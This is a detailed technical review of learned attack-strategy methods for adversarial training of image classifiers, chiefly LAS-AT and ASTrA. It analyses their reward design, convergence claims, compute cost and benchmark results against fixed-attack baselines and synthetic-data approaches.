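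Jia and colleagues chose $k$ by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Accuracies in the table are percentages. The approximate number of strategy updates is calculated from 391 batches per epoch over 110 epochs.

| Training | Strategy updates | Clean | PGD-10 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | none | 82.56 | 53.15 | 261 |
| $k$ = 1 | 43,000 | 82.88 | 53.71 | 1,378 |
| $k$ = 10 | 4,300 | 82.38 | 53.89 | 432 |
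| $k$ = 20 | 2,150 | 82.00 | 53.53 | 418 |
| $k$ = 40 | 1,080 | 82.30 | 54.29 | 365 |
| $k$ = 60 | 720 | 82.10 | 53.85 | 333 |

At $k$ = 40, LAS-PGD-AT takes 40% longer to train than PGD-AT. The supplement's estimate is at most 52.5% longer, based on up to 15 attack iterations for each target update plus 10/40 for the strategy network, or 15.25 compared with 10 for PGD-AT. This estimate includes only attack iterations, so it understates the time that strategy updates take. At $k$ = 1, the same formula gives 25 iterations, 2.5 times as many as PGD-AT, but the measured training time was 5.3 times that of PGD-AT.

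Judging by the difference between $k$ = 1 and $k$ = 40, one strategy update takes about 1.4 seconds, roughly as long as four PGD-AT updates. At $k$ = 40, all the strategy updates together would then take only about 26 of the 104 extra minutes. The rest must come from training the target network on the chosen attacks. This is slightly odd, because iteration counts drawn evenly from 3 to 15 average 9, one fewer than PGD-AT uses. A likely explanation is that the GPU processes the batch together until the longest attack finishes, and among 128 images at least one will almost always draw 15 iterations. Grouping images by iteration count might therefore save much of the extra time.

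The accuracies show no trend with $k$. The run with 43,000 strategy updates did slightly worse than the run with 1,080, and the five results span less than 0.8 points, with a sampling error of about half a point each. Because $k$ = 40 was chosen for scoring highest, its accuracy is probably slightly overstated. If the gain came from matching attacks to images, a strategy network with 40 times as many updates should do at least as well, unless the extra updates hurt, for instance by moving the network towards large budgets too early. The table therefore doesn't show whether matching drives the gain, but it suggests that a barely trained strategy network already provides most of the benefit.

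### Credit in a shared trial update

In the paper's formulas, each strategy is evaluated by a trial update on that strategy's example alone. Taken literally, this means a batch of 128 images needs 128 updated copies of the target network, each with its own ten-step attack. A single trial update on the whole batch would take less computation, and the implementation seems to do this, since a strategy update takes only as long as four ordinary training steps.

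This shortcut changes what the strategy network learns. Let $v_n$ be the weight gradient of the loss on image $n$'s adversarial example. As before, let $u_n$ combine the gradients on the two tests, $u_n=2v_{\text{ref},n}+4v_{\text{clean},n}$. The shared update is

$$\hat w=w-\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}v_m,$$

and to first order the reward for image $n$ becomes

$$R_n\approx C_n+L_{1,n}+\frac{\lambda}{N}\,v_n^{\top}u_n+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{m\ne n}v_m^{\top}u_n.$$

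The last sum depends on the other images' strategies, which the algorithm drew independently of $a_n$. The sum therefore has zero expected effect on the learning for image $n$ and only adds noise. The image's own contribution to the lookahead remains but is divided by $N = 128$, while its current loss $L_{1,n}$ is not scaled down.

With a separate trial update, the strong strategy gained 0.6 over the milder one from current loss but lost 0.9 in the lookahead, so the milder one scored higher. In a shared batch, the lookahead difference shrinks to about 0.007, and the strong strategy scores higher. If the implementation works this way, the strategy network is almost entirely maximising the current loss. That would explain why changing the reward weights or the reference attack made so little difference, and it fits the drift towards large budgets.

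Giving every image the batch's average reward would restore the intended balance. The part of that average which depends on strategy $a_n$ is

$$\frac1N\big(L_{1,n}+\lambda\,v_n^{\top}\bar u\big),$$

where $\bar u$ is the average of $u_m$ over the batch. This version would also credit a strategy for helping the network with other images, which makes memorising a single image less rewarding. The price is more noise in the part that comes from $L_1$. Even with a good baseline, its signal relative to the noise would fall by a factor of about $\sqrt{128}$, or 11.

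### What the convergence theorem proves

Jia and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns the average squared gradient of the combined objective $L_0$ over $T$ updates of $w$. The target network's learning rate must be suitably small, and the strategy network must be within δ of optimal, in a sense defined below. In notation close to that of the DART bound, the theorem states

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb E\|\nabla_w L_0(w_t)\|^2\;\le\;4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{B\Delta}{T}}+\frac{5M^2\delta}{\mu}.$$

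Here σ, $B$ and Δ mean the same as in the DART bound, with $L_0$ as the objective. $M$ bounds how fast the gradient with respect to $w$ changes as θ changes, and μ is the strong concavity constant of $L_0$ in θ. The second term now reflects an imperfect strategy network.

The bound has nearly the same form as the one Wang and colleagues proved for DART, with a 5 where theirs has a 2. More importantly, the two bounds assume concavity in different variables. DART's bound requires the loss to be strongly concave in the pixels, inside a small box around each image, which is doubtful but conceivable if the box is small enough. LAS-AT's bound requires the loss to be strongly concave in the weights of a ResNet-18, which is less plausible.

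A softmax network cannot satisfy this. Take one of the three output layers and add the same vector to the weights of every option. All of its logits rise by the same amount, the softmax cancels the shift, and every probability stays the same. The new weights θ′ therefore give the same $L_0$ as θ, and so does every point between them. But strong concavity requires

$$L_0\Big(\tfrac{\theta+\theta'}{2}\Big)\ge\tfrac12L_0(\theta)+\tfrac12L_0(\theta')+\frac{\mu}{8}\|\theta-\theta'\|^2,$$

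so the midpoint would have to be strictly better than both ends. No positive μ is possible, however the rest of the network behaves, unless the allowed set of weights excludes every such shift. A penalty on large weights would add curvature in this direction but wouldn't make the remaining layers concave.

Correcting the concavity assumption would not be enough to fix the proof, because it also updates $w$ on $L_0$ instead of $L_1$. Jia and colleagues also define $L_0$ as positive, which would guarantee a finite Δ, but the example strategies had totals of −4.2 and −3.9.

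Another gap concerns δ. The proof requires the strategy network to be nearly optimal for the current target network at every update, in the sense that

$$(\theta^*-\hat\theta)^{\top}\nabla_\theta L_0(\hat\theta,w)\le\delta,$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the current strategy network and $\theta^*$ the best one. In practice θ takes one small, noisy step after every 40 updates of $w$. Nothing in the algorithm measures δ or keeps it small.

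A conditional result still holds for a different game, in which both players share one objective with a lower bound and the attacker's side is strongly concave. If the attacker gets within δ of its best response before each of the defender's updates, the defender's gradient is off by at most $M\sqrt{\delta/\mu}$, as in DART, and these errors do not build up over training. The defender can therefore approach a point where its gradient is small even if the attacker is imperfect. However, a small gradient of the training objective implies nothing about robust accuracy on new images.

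### Is alternating training stable?

Two networks that learn against each other can circle an equilibrium or move away from it, even in a very simple game. If one player chooses $u$ to minimise $uv$ and the other chooses $v$ to maximise it, the equilibrium is $u=v=0$. When both take gradient steps of 0.1 at the same time, their squared distance from the equilibrium grows by 1% per round, so after 100 rounds they are 1.64 times as far away as at the start. When they alternate, with the second player responding to the first player's new position, they circle forever within a bounded region. Adding a small penalty, $0.05u^2-0.05v^2$, to the objective makes even simultaneous steps converge.

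Similar behaviour appears in games between networks. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (Flokas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2021) studies games that are irregular in the players' weights but convex for one player and concave for the other in their outputs. If this hidden game is strictly convex-concave, gradient descent-ascent typically reaches the equilibrium. If it is convex-concave but not strictly so, the method may not reach any equilibrium, though standard regularisation makes it converge to the solution of a slightly altered game.

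Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, proved that alternating updates reach an approximate equilibrium with high probability when both players are sufficiently wide two-layer networks. Simultaneous updates can diverge in the same kind of game. The required width grows as $n^3/d$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images and 3,072 inputs, $n^3/d$ is about 40 billion, before constants and logarithmic factors. The proof also assumes that one player's gain is the other's loss, but LAS-AT's two networks partly share goals. The theorem therefore supports alternating updates in general but gives no guarantee for LAS-AT.

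Practical experience in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, suggests that the attack budget can cause instability. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reimplements a method that alternates between training an agent and training an adversary, a second network that disturbs what the agent observes. The adversary trained with the full budget throughout, while the agent's budget followed a schedule. The paper describes this schedule as important for the agent's convergence, although the original implementation had none. LAS-AT also has no such schedule. It allows budgets of up to 15 from the first batch, but initially mixes them with small ones.

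Several features of LAS-AT probably make it more stable than most two-network games. The strategy network can only choose from a fixed list of PGD settings, so at worst it can attack every image at the most harmful setting on the list. The strategy network also changes slowly, with a learning rate of 0.001 against the target network's initial 0.1. Between strategy updates, the target network takes 40 ordinary training steps on a fixed mixture of attacks.

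A more plausible failure is that the strategy network settles on one option too early. Once an option has a probability of 0.99, the gradient for its logit is only 0.01 times the reward when it is drawn, and the other options are rarely drawn. Jia and colleagues' reward includes no term to keep the probabilities spread out. By the end of their run, the strategy network had narrowed its choices to several large budgets but had not settled on one.

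## How much robustness does a learned strategy add?

Jia and colleagues compared fixed and learned strategies in 13 pairs of training runs on five datasets. The learned strategy raised AutoAttack accuracy in all 13, by 0.75 to 2.96 points, and clean accuracy in 12. But the gain is smaller against better baselines with fixed attacks, and the experiments don't separate the effect of learning from the effect of training on a changing mixture of attacks.

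### Results on CIFAR-10

The main comparison uses WideResNet-34-10 and a test budget of 8. Each LAS version uses the training settings of the method it extends but replaces the fixed attack strategy with a learned one. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 85.17 | 55.08 | 53.91 | 51.69 |
| LAS-PGD-AT | 86.23 | 56.49 | 55.73 | 53.58 |
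| TRADES | 85.72 | 56.10 | 53.87 | 53.40 |
| LAS-TRADES | 85.24 | 57.07 | 55.45 | 54.15 |
| AWP | 85.57 | 58.13 | 56.03 | 53.90 |
| LAS-AWP | 87.74 | 60.16 | 58.22 | 55.52 |
| GAIRAT | 86.30 | 59.54 | 45.57 | 40.30 |

Against AutoAttack, the learned strategy raised accuracy by 1.89 points for PGD-AT, 0.75 for TRADES and 1.62 for AWP. Clean accuracy, which usually falls as robustness increases, also rose by 1.06 points for PGD-AT and 2.17 for AWP, but it fell by 0.48 points for TRADES.

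GAIRAT (geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training) shows why AutoAttack accuracy is the figure to look at. The method gives more weight to images close to the decision boundary. Its 59.54% accuracy against PGD-20 is second only to LAS-AWP in the table, but its 40.30% against AutoAttack is 11 points worse than plain PGD-AT. Most of the difference already appears under CW, so adversarial examples exist for these images, but PGD with cross-entropy fails to find them. The weakness seems to depend on how the network was trained, because RobustBench lists another GAIRAT network, trained with extra data, at 59.64% against AutoAttack.

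The LAS networks do not have this problem. Their accuracy is 2.9 to 4.6 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, compared with 2.7 to 4.2 points lower for the methods they extend. For PGD-AT, the learned strategy improves accuracy slightly more under AutoAttack than under PGD-20.

AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. The top AutoAttack score on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list is 75.28%, for a network with an added operation called MeanSparse, but a further attack that approximates the operation's gradient lowers the score to 73.10%. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues try to limit such cases in *RobustBench* by accepting only classifiers that have nonzero gradients, make no random choices and run no optimisation when they classify an image. LAS-AT meets these conditions because its random draws happen only during training and the finished target network is an ordinary classifier.

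### Noise and the choice of baseline

Jia and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. The sampling error of the difference between two networks is at most about 0.7 points here, and probably less because both are tested on the same images. The gains for PGD-AT and AWP are clearly larger than this error, while the gain for TRADES is about the same size.

Four LAS-PGD-AT runs in the supplement give a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. They differ only in the reference attack, and their AutoAttack accuracies agree within 0.2 points. If the reference attack has no real effect, these are four repeats of one experiment, though they would understate the variation if all four started from the same random seed. The main comparison uses the lowest of the four results, so Jia and colleagues did not inflate their headline figure by picking the best reference attack.

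The choice of baseline matters more. The PGD-AT baseline for LAS-PGD-AT has 51.69% accuracy against AutoAttack, but Pang and colleagues got 52.19% from the same architecture, and *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports 52.60%. Over the highest of these baselines, LAS-PGD-AT adds about one point instead of 1.89. Changes that need no second network give similar gains. Gowal and colleagues added 1.0 point to PGD-AT by raising the fixed perturbation budget to 9.6, and 1.4 points by averaging the network's weights. For TRADES, Pang and colleagues gained at least 2.0 points from a better weight decay, while a learned strategy added 0.75.

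The comparison also leaves out a relevant fixed-attack baseline for LAS-AWP. The AWP row in the table combines weight perturbation with PGD-AT. Combining it with TRADES instead, still with a fixed ten-step attack, gives 56.17% robust accuracy, 0.65 points more than LAS-AWP. LAS-AWP has 2.4 points higher clean accuracy, so it remains attractive to someone who cares about both robustness and clean accuracy.

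RobustBench's entry for LAS-AT with this architecture has 84.98% clean accuracy and 56.26% accuracy against AutoAttack. These figures match none of the three LAS networks in the paper. The next entry down, AWP with TRADES, has 85.36% and 56.17%. The LAS-AT entry probably extends that method, though the leaderboard doesn't show this. If so, the learned strategy added 0.09 points against AutoAttack, or nine of the 10,000 test images, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.38 points.

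The leaderboard entry confirms roughly how robust the trained network is, as far as AutoAttack can establish. Croce and colleagues distribute the weights, so anyone can download the network and attack it. But attacking the downloaded network is a weaker test than repeating the training, because it can't show whether a fixed strategy would have produced an equally good network.

### Results on other datasets

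The remaining comparisons cover CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, ImageNet and GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign photographs. Jia and colleagues used the wide network for CIFAR-100, small 18-layer networks for Tiny ImageNet and GTSRB, and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Each cell shows the accuracy in per cent with the fixed strategy, then with the learned one.

| Dataset | Method extended | Clean | AutoAttack | AutoAttack gain |
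|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-AT | 60.89 → 61.80 | 27.86 → 29.03 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 58.61 → 60.62 | 25.94 → 28.12 | 2.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | AWP | 60.38 → 64.89 | 28.86 → 30.77 | 1.91 |
| Tiny ImageNet | PGD-AT | 43.98 → 44.86 | 13.78 → 16.74 | 2.96 |
| Tiny ImageNet | TRADES | 39.16 → 41.38 | 12.32 → 14.08 | 1.76 |
| Tiny ImageNet | AWP | 41.48 → 45.26 | 17.34 → 18.42 | 1.08 |
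| GTSRB | PGD-AT | 90.49 → 92.27 | 60.80 → 62.64 | 1.84 |
| GTSRB | TRADES | 88.17 → 90.26 | 61.35 → 62.59 | 1.24 |
| GTSRB | AWP | 92.68 → 93.79 | 61.66 → 64.44 | 2.78 |
| ImageNet | PGD-AT | 47.86 → 48.03 | 15.23 → 16.56 | 1.33 |

Including the three CIFAR-10 results, the average gain is 1.7 points. Any one gain could be partly luck, but luck could hardly explain gains in all 13 pairs. This consistency is the best evidence that LAS-AT as a whole improves on the methods it extends, at least with the settings Jia and colleagues used. It doesn't rule out a cause that all 13 pairs share, such as baselines that are all slightly too weak.

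AWP is a useful comparison because it is also an addition to PGD-AT but keeps the attack fixed. Averaged over the four datasets with results for both, AWP alone added 1.9 points of AutoAttack accuracy and the learned strategy alone added 2.0. AWP lengthens training by about 8%, whereas LAS-PGD-AT took 40% longer to train than PGD-AT, so AWP is the better choice for anyone using only one.

LAS-AWP was also 3.8 points above PGD-AT on average, close to the 3.9-point sum of the two gains. This suggests that the learned strategy does something different from perturbing the weights. The evidence is loose, though, because LAS-AWP chooses from stronger attacks than LAS-PGD-AT and, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, trains for 200 epochs instead of 110.

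On CIFAR-100, Jia and colleagues also compared LAS-AT with learnable boundary guided adversarial training (LBGAT), which guides the robust network with the logits of another network trained on clean images. LBGAT's accuracy against AutoAttack was 29.33%, slightly higher than LAS-PGD-AT's and lower than LAS-AWP's. With the larger WideResNet-34-20, LAS-AWP was more accurate than LBGAT by 1.7 points against AutoAttack and 4.8 points on clean images.

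The ImageNet result is the only one on a large dataset of full-sized photographs, and it covers just one method. Jia and colleagues kept the test budget at 8 for ImageNet, twice what RobustBench uses, so their 16.56% can't be compared with its rankings.

Moving to a new dataset also takes some manual adjustment. In the published training commands, the maximum number of iterations for LAS-PGD-AT falls from 14 on CIFAR-10 to 12 on CIFAR-100, while the largest budget for LAS-TRADES rises from 9 to 10. Jia and colleagues do not explain these changes or report how much they affect the results.

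### What the lookahead contributes

Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the current loss ($L_1$) alone and with one or both lookahead terms added, for attacked images ($L_2$) and clean ones ($L_3$), to find out what each part of the reward adds. The table's first row comes from a separate experiment with the same network and a fixed strategy, and they give no AutoAttack figure for it.

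| Reward | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (PGD-AT) | 82.56 | 53.15 | – |
| $L_1$ | 81.83 | 53.88 | 49.06 |
| $L_1$ and $L_2$ | 81.54 | 53.98 | 49.34 |
| $L_1$ and $L_3$ | 81.90 | 53.89 | 49.20 |
| All three | 82.30 | 54.29 | 49.89 |

With $L_1$ alone, the strategy network provides nearly two thirds of the gain against PGD-10. For AutoAttack, the closest available baseline is the ResNet-18 of Pang and colleagues, which has almost the same clean accuracy and scores 48.51%. Over this baseline, $L_1$ adds about 0.5 points and the two lookahead terms add another 0.8.

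The lookahead probably adds closer to half a point. The 49.89% in the last row comes from the best of nine runs with different weights on $L_2$ and $L_3$, and Jia and colleagues chose those weights by test accuracy. The average of the nine is 49.54%. All nine still beat the one run with $L_1$ alone, so the lookahead does seem to help a little. A few more runs with $L_1$ alone would make this conclusion much firmer.

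Its effect on clean accuracy is less certain. The main paper gives 82.3% for the full reward, while the supplement gives 82.05% for what appears to be the same run, since the robust accuracy figures are identical. With the lower figure, the full reward improves clean accuracy over $L_1$ alone by 0.2 points instead of 0.5. Either way, clean accuracy with this small network is no higher than with a fixed strategy.

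### Separating learning from a changing mixture

LAS-AT trains the target network on attacks of many strengths, where PGD-AT uses one. It also shifts the mixture towards large budgets as training proceeds, and its strategy network can match the attack to the image. Only the last difference requires a network that takes images as input, since a person could write the first two into an ordinary schedule.

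The recorded budgets do not show how much the strategy adapted to individual images. Jia and colleagues plotted the budgets for three randomly chosen images and described the same pattern for each, with small budgets early on and larger ones later. A schedule that ignored the images would produce this pattern too. Better evidence would be how much the budgets differ between images within one epoch, and whether ambiguous images get smaller ones, as they do in the instance-adaptive method of Balaji and colleagues, but the paper reports neither.

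An experiment that needs fairly little compute could settle whether matching strategies to images adds robustness. Researchers would record how often the strategy network chooses each strategy in each epoch of a LAS-AT run, then train a new target network with strategies drawn at the same frequencies but assigned to images at random. The new network would get the same mixture of strategies, and the same drift in that mixture over training, without the matching or any strategy updates. If it were as robust as the LAS-AT network, the matching would not have added robustness. A second run with strategies drawn evenly throughout training would measure what the drift adds.

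Jia and colleagues include no such control. Their closest experiment compares LAS-PGD-AT with random search and two learned methods, OHL and AdvHP, using the wide network on CIFAR-10. OHL and AdvHP were developed for data augmentation, where they learn which distortions to apply to training images. Here, both methods used LAS-AT's strategy network and ranges, so only the reward differed. LAS-PGD-AT had the highest robust accuracy against every attack, according to a bar chart that gives no exact figures.

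The comparison with OHL and AdvHP tests the reward. In its original form, AdvHP favours choices that raise the training loss, which makes it much like LAS-AT with $L_1$ alone. However, the learning-rate schedules may have differed. According to the supplement, the rate fell at epochs 105 and 110 out of 110 for OHL and AdvHP, but at 100 and 105 for LAS-PGD-AT. Unless this is a misprint, OHL and AdvHP spent half as many epochs at a reduced learning rate. This could have lowered their robust accuracy, which tends to jump soon after the first cut.

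Random search might be the missing control, but Jia and colleagues do not say how they ran it. Usually it means picking several settings at random, training a whole network with each, and keeping the best. That would again test a fixed strategy. Drawing a new random strategy for every image would be much more informative, because it would reproduce the mixture of strategies without any learning.

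Indirect evidence suggests that learning contributes little. LAS-PGD-AT did no better when the strategy network had 40 times as many updates, and the random draws provide a broad mixture of attacks before the first update. But a mixture alone hardly explains the results for LAS-AWP. With ResNet-18, AWP lost about two points of clean accuracy for each unit of fixed budget above 8. The published budget options for LAS-AWP run from 7 to 15 and average 11, so a mixture of them should give roughly 75% clean accuracy. Even the wider range in the paper, which averages 9, should give about 79%. LAS-AWP reached 83.03%, higher than AWP's 80.72% at a fixed budget of 8.

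Matching could explain this if the strategy network learned to give smaller budgets to the images that large budgets damage most. It would have to do so very well, since the published options never go below 7. Training on a mixture may also do less harm than the average budget suggests, or the two training programs may differ in a way the paper doesn't mention. A quick way to find out would be to run the LAS-AWP program with a fixed attack in place of the strategy network.

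Extra computation is unlikely to explain the added robustness. No experiment tests the baselines with 40% more training time, but making AWP's attacks 50% longer raised its AutoAttack accuracy by only 0.18 points.

### Comparison with hand-made schedules

Jia and colleagues also claim a large advantage over earlier schedules written by hand. They trained LAS-AT with WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 and compared it with older results for the curriculum method, DART and FAT. LAS-AT has the highest accuracy against FGSM, PGD-20 and CW, at 67.16%, 55.61% and 54.31%. FAT is second against all three, at 65.94%, 49.86% and 48.65%. FAT is more accurate on clean images, at 87.97% compared with 84.95% for LAS-AT.

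LAS-AT leads FAT by 5.75 points against PGD-20. But in the same paper's main CIFAR-10 comparison, with the same architecture, PGD-AT with a fixed strategy and early stopping reaches 55.08%. LAS-AT leads this method, which has no schedule, by only 0.53 points. Most of its apparent advantage over FAT therefore comes from better training settings, and the comparison with FAT is weak evidence that a learned schedule is better than a hand-made one.

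The comparison also isn't quite the like-for-like test it appears to be. The supplement describes all the methods as trained with their default settings, while the main paper takes the results of the older methods from the FAT paper. LAS-AT trained for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150, whereas FAT cut it at 60 and 90. FAT trades some robustness for clean accuracy, and its clean accuracy is three points higher than that of LAS-AT. (Zhang and colleagues give 87.00% for the FAT network with these robust figures, not 87.97%, which would make the difference two points.)

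The same FAT figures appear in the main CIFAR-10 comparison, with an AutoAttack accuracy of 47.48%. RobustBench lists a FAT network of the same architecture at 53.51%, almost equal to the 53.58% of LAS-PGD-AT. The FAT network's clean accuracy of 84.52% is close to that of TRADES, so it is probably the version of FAT that builds on TRADES. FAT at its best is therefore much closer to LAS-PGD-AT than in either comparison, although LAS-PGD-AT still has 1.7 points higher clean accuracy.

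In LAS-AT's favour, its 55.61% comes from the last of the 200 epochs, by which point robust overfitting has usually lowered robust accuracy. LAS-PGD-AT, trained for 110 epochs with early stopping, reached 56.49% against the same attack, less than a point higher. When Rice and colleagues trained a smaller network to the end with a fixed strategy, it finished eight points below its peak.

This suggests that the learned strategy prevents most robust overfitting, which would be more useful than a one-point gain at the best epoch. It would also remove the need to choose that epoch with test or validation images. Jia and colleagues don't pursue this, and they give no last-epoch result for PGD-AT with the same network and 200-epoch schedule, so the small drop could also come from the network's size or the training settings. AWP also reduces robust overfitting, and it does so with a fixed attack.

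### The gain next to data and scale

In 2022, LAS-AWP slightly improved on the best CIFAR-10 robustness result obtained without additional data. With WideResNet-70-16, its accuracy against AutoAttack was 57.61%, compared with 57.20% for the network of Gowal and colleagues. The two training methods also differ in that LAS-AWP perturbs the weights, so the 0.41-point gain can't be credited to the learned strategy alone.

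Training on synthetic images has since produced much larger gains. A generative model trained on the original photographs can supply millions of new images, and adversarial training then uses both. RobustBench lists results for the same architecture with different amounts of synthetic data. Accuracies are percentages, and the last column gives the lowest accuracy any known attack has achieved.

| Training of WideResNet-70-16 | Synthetic images | Clean | Robust |
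|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues (2020) | none | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| LAS-AWP (2022) | none | 85.66 | 57.61 |
| Synthetic data (2021) | 1 million | 88.54 | 64.20 |
| More synthetic data (2021) | 100 million | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| Better image generator (2023) | 50 million | 93.25 | 70.69 |

The first million synthetic images came with a gain of about seven points over the 2020 network, roughly 15 times the gain of LAS-AWP, though other changes to the recipes may account for some of it. The 2023 network in the last row, from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used half as many synthetic images as the one before it but scored 4.6 points higher. More data can also make up for a smaller network. A PreActResNet-18 trained with 100 million synthetic images reaches 58.50%, more than LAS-AWP reaches with a far larger network.

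The best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench is now a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), trained with 300 million synthetic images. It has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, and the latter is 16 points higher than that of LAS-AWP. All of the top ten entries rely on at least 20 million synthetic images, either directly or through a network they build on. Their leaderboard descriptions also mention changes to the architecture and loss, and combinations of several networks, but no learned attacks. RobustBench does not record training attacks, so this is only weak evidence that most top entries use fixed ones.

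Progress has been slow among networks trained without additional data. The best such entry reaches 58.09%, less than one point above the 2020 result, and LAS-AWP had already made half of that gain in 2022. With WideResNet-34-10, five methods that use no additional data now rank above LAS-AT, at 56.94% to 58.04%. A gain of half a point is therefore respectable in this category, though it is small compared with the effect of more data.

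The leaderboard may be missing recent work. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks on it for this threat model, published between 2018 and 2024. The robust networks' clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10, and 17.5 points lower on CIFAR-100, than that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture.

An ordinary WideResNet-28-10, a close relative of the network that Jia and colleagues used, has a clean accuracy of 96.0% on CIFAR-10 and 80.75% on CIFAR-100, according to Bunzel. AWP's clean accuracy is about 10 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 20 points lower on CIFAR-100. LAS-AWP recovers a little over a fifth of the loss on both datasets. Synthetic data recovers more, since the best CIFAR-10 network is only about two points below the ordinary one.

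*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarises work on CIFAR-10 in which robust accuracy grew with more data and larger networks but levelled off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people. Low-quality synthetic images also limited the gains. The gap between 74% and 90% is still wide, and a better choice of attack might help to close it.

Jia and colleagues did not try LAS-AT with synthetic data, so it is unclear whether the two gains would add up. Gowal and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt it, because raising the fixed training budget helped PGD-AT much less once they added extra unlabelled images. If a learned strategy helps mainly by reducing overfitting to a small training set, its benefit would probably shrink in the same way.

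## Does a learned strategy work beyond labelled images?

LAS-AT needs a label for every training image, because both PGD and the reward use the loss on the correct class. Unlabelled images are much cheaper to collect. *ASTrA* (Chhipa, Vashishtha and colleagues, 2025) adapted the strategy network to training without labels by replacing the classification loss with one that compares images with each other.

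### Contrastive pretraining and how to attack it

Contrastive pretraining teaches a network to recognise that two altered copies of a photograph come from the same original. The program makes two copies, or views, of every image in a batch, each with its own random crop and colour changes. An encoder, which is a classifier without its final layer, turns each view into a list of features. A small extra network, the projector, then maps the features to a vector $z$. If views $i$ and $j$ come from the same image, the contrastive loss for view $i$ is

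$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)},$$

where sim measures how similar two vectors are and the constant τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between them. The loss is low when a view resembles its partner much more than it resembles the views of other images. With two images there are four views, so each view has one partner and two competitors. If the exponential is 8 for the partner and 1 for each competitor, the loss is −log(8/10), or 0.22. If an attack lowers the partner's value to 2, the loss rises to 0.69.

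PGD can raise this contrastive loss without labels. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, used this to build adversarial contrastive learning (ACL), the baseline for ASTrA. Their attack alters both views of an image to push their vectors apart, and the encoder learns to bring them together. The training loss weights the clean pair and the attacked pair equally. Both pairs pass through the same weights but have separate normalisation layers, because clean and attacked images produce features with very different statistics.

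After pretraining, a classifier trained on labelled images replaces the projector. Jiang and colleagues pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs and then trained the whole network with TRADES. Pretraining raised clean accuracy from 79.90% to 82.19% and accuracy against PGD from 49.36% to 52.82%, compared with TRADES from random weights. The benefit was much larger when labels were scarce. With labels for 1% of the images, robust accuracy was 50.67%, compared with 30.46% for an earlier method that also used the unlabelled images.

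### How ASTrA chooses its attacks

ACL uses one fixed attack throughout pretraining. ASTrA adds a strategy network, again a ResNet-18, which takes the augmented views as input and outputs probabilities for budgets from 3 to 15, step sizes from 1 to 6 and iteration counts from 3 to 14. PGD starts from a random point and uses settings sampled from these probabilities to raise the contrastive loss.

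The strategy network's reward is

$$R=L_{\text{adv}}-L_{\text{clean}},$$

where $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the contrastive loss on the attacked views and $L_{\text{clean}}$ the loss on the unattacked ones. The target network minimises a different quantity,

$$\tfrac12\big(L_{\text{clean}}+L_{\text{adv}}\big)+\tfrac12L_{\text{mixed}}.$$

The new mixed contrastive loss, $L_{\text{mixed}}$, pairs a clean view with its own attacked copy, whereas ACL only pairs clean views with each other and attacked views with each other. Chhipa and colleagues added the loss to bring the features of clean and attacked images closer together.

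For most batches, the algorithm samples a strategy, attacks the views and updates the target network. On every tenth batch, before updating the target network, it also samples a separate set of strategies, runs the attacks, computes the reward and updates the strategy network with REINFORCE. It computes the reward without a trial update to the target network, so the reward doesn't measure whether training on an attack would improve it.

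### The clean term does not affect the choice

Chhipa and colleagues say that the reward balances robustness against clean accuracy. However, the target network's weights are fixed while the algorithm computes the reward, and $L_{\text{clean}}$ uses only unattacked views. $L_{\text{clean}}$ is therefore the same for every strategy, so subtracting it acts as a baseline and does not change the expected gradient.

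Chhipa and colleagues acknowledge that the clean loss does not depend on θ. They argue that it still guides the strategy network, because a large clean loss lowers the reward and so discourages attacks that harm clean performance. But the clean loss lowers every attack's reward by the same amount, so it does not change the expected gradient. Suppose two strategies are equally likely and have adversarial losses of 5 and 4. With a clean loss of 3, their rewards are 2 and 1. With a clean loss of 1, they are 4 and 3. The expected gradient for the stronger strategy's logit is +0.25 in both cases.

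The clean term can still reduce noise in the gradient. Without it, a single draw in this example gives the stronger strategy's logit a gradient of either +2.5 or −2.0. With a clean loss of 3, the possible values are +1.0 and −0.5, which are much closer to the average. The clean term therefore acts as a rough baseline, which the published LAS-AT update lacks, although ASTrA includes the term for another reason.

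A strategy affects the clean loss once the target network has trained on its examples. The $L_3$ term in LAS-AT captures some of this effect by measuring the clean loss after a trial update. ASTrA rewards a strategy only for its effects before the target network trains on those examples.

On average, then, the strategy network learns only to raise the adversarial loss, which should favour the largest budgets. But on CIFAR-10 it settled mainly on budgets of 7, 11 and 13. Chhipa and colleagues call these values optimal, though it is hard to see why 11 and 13 would be good choices and 12 would not.

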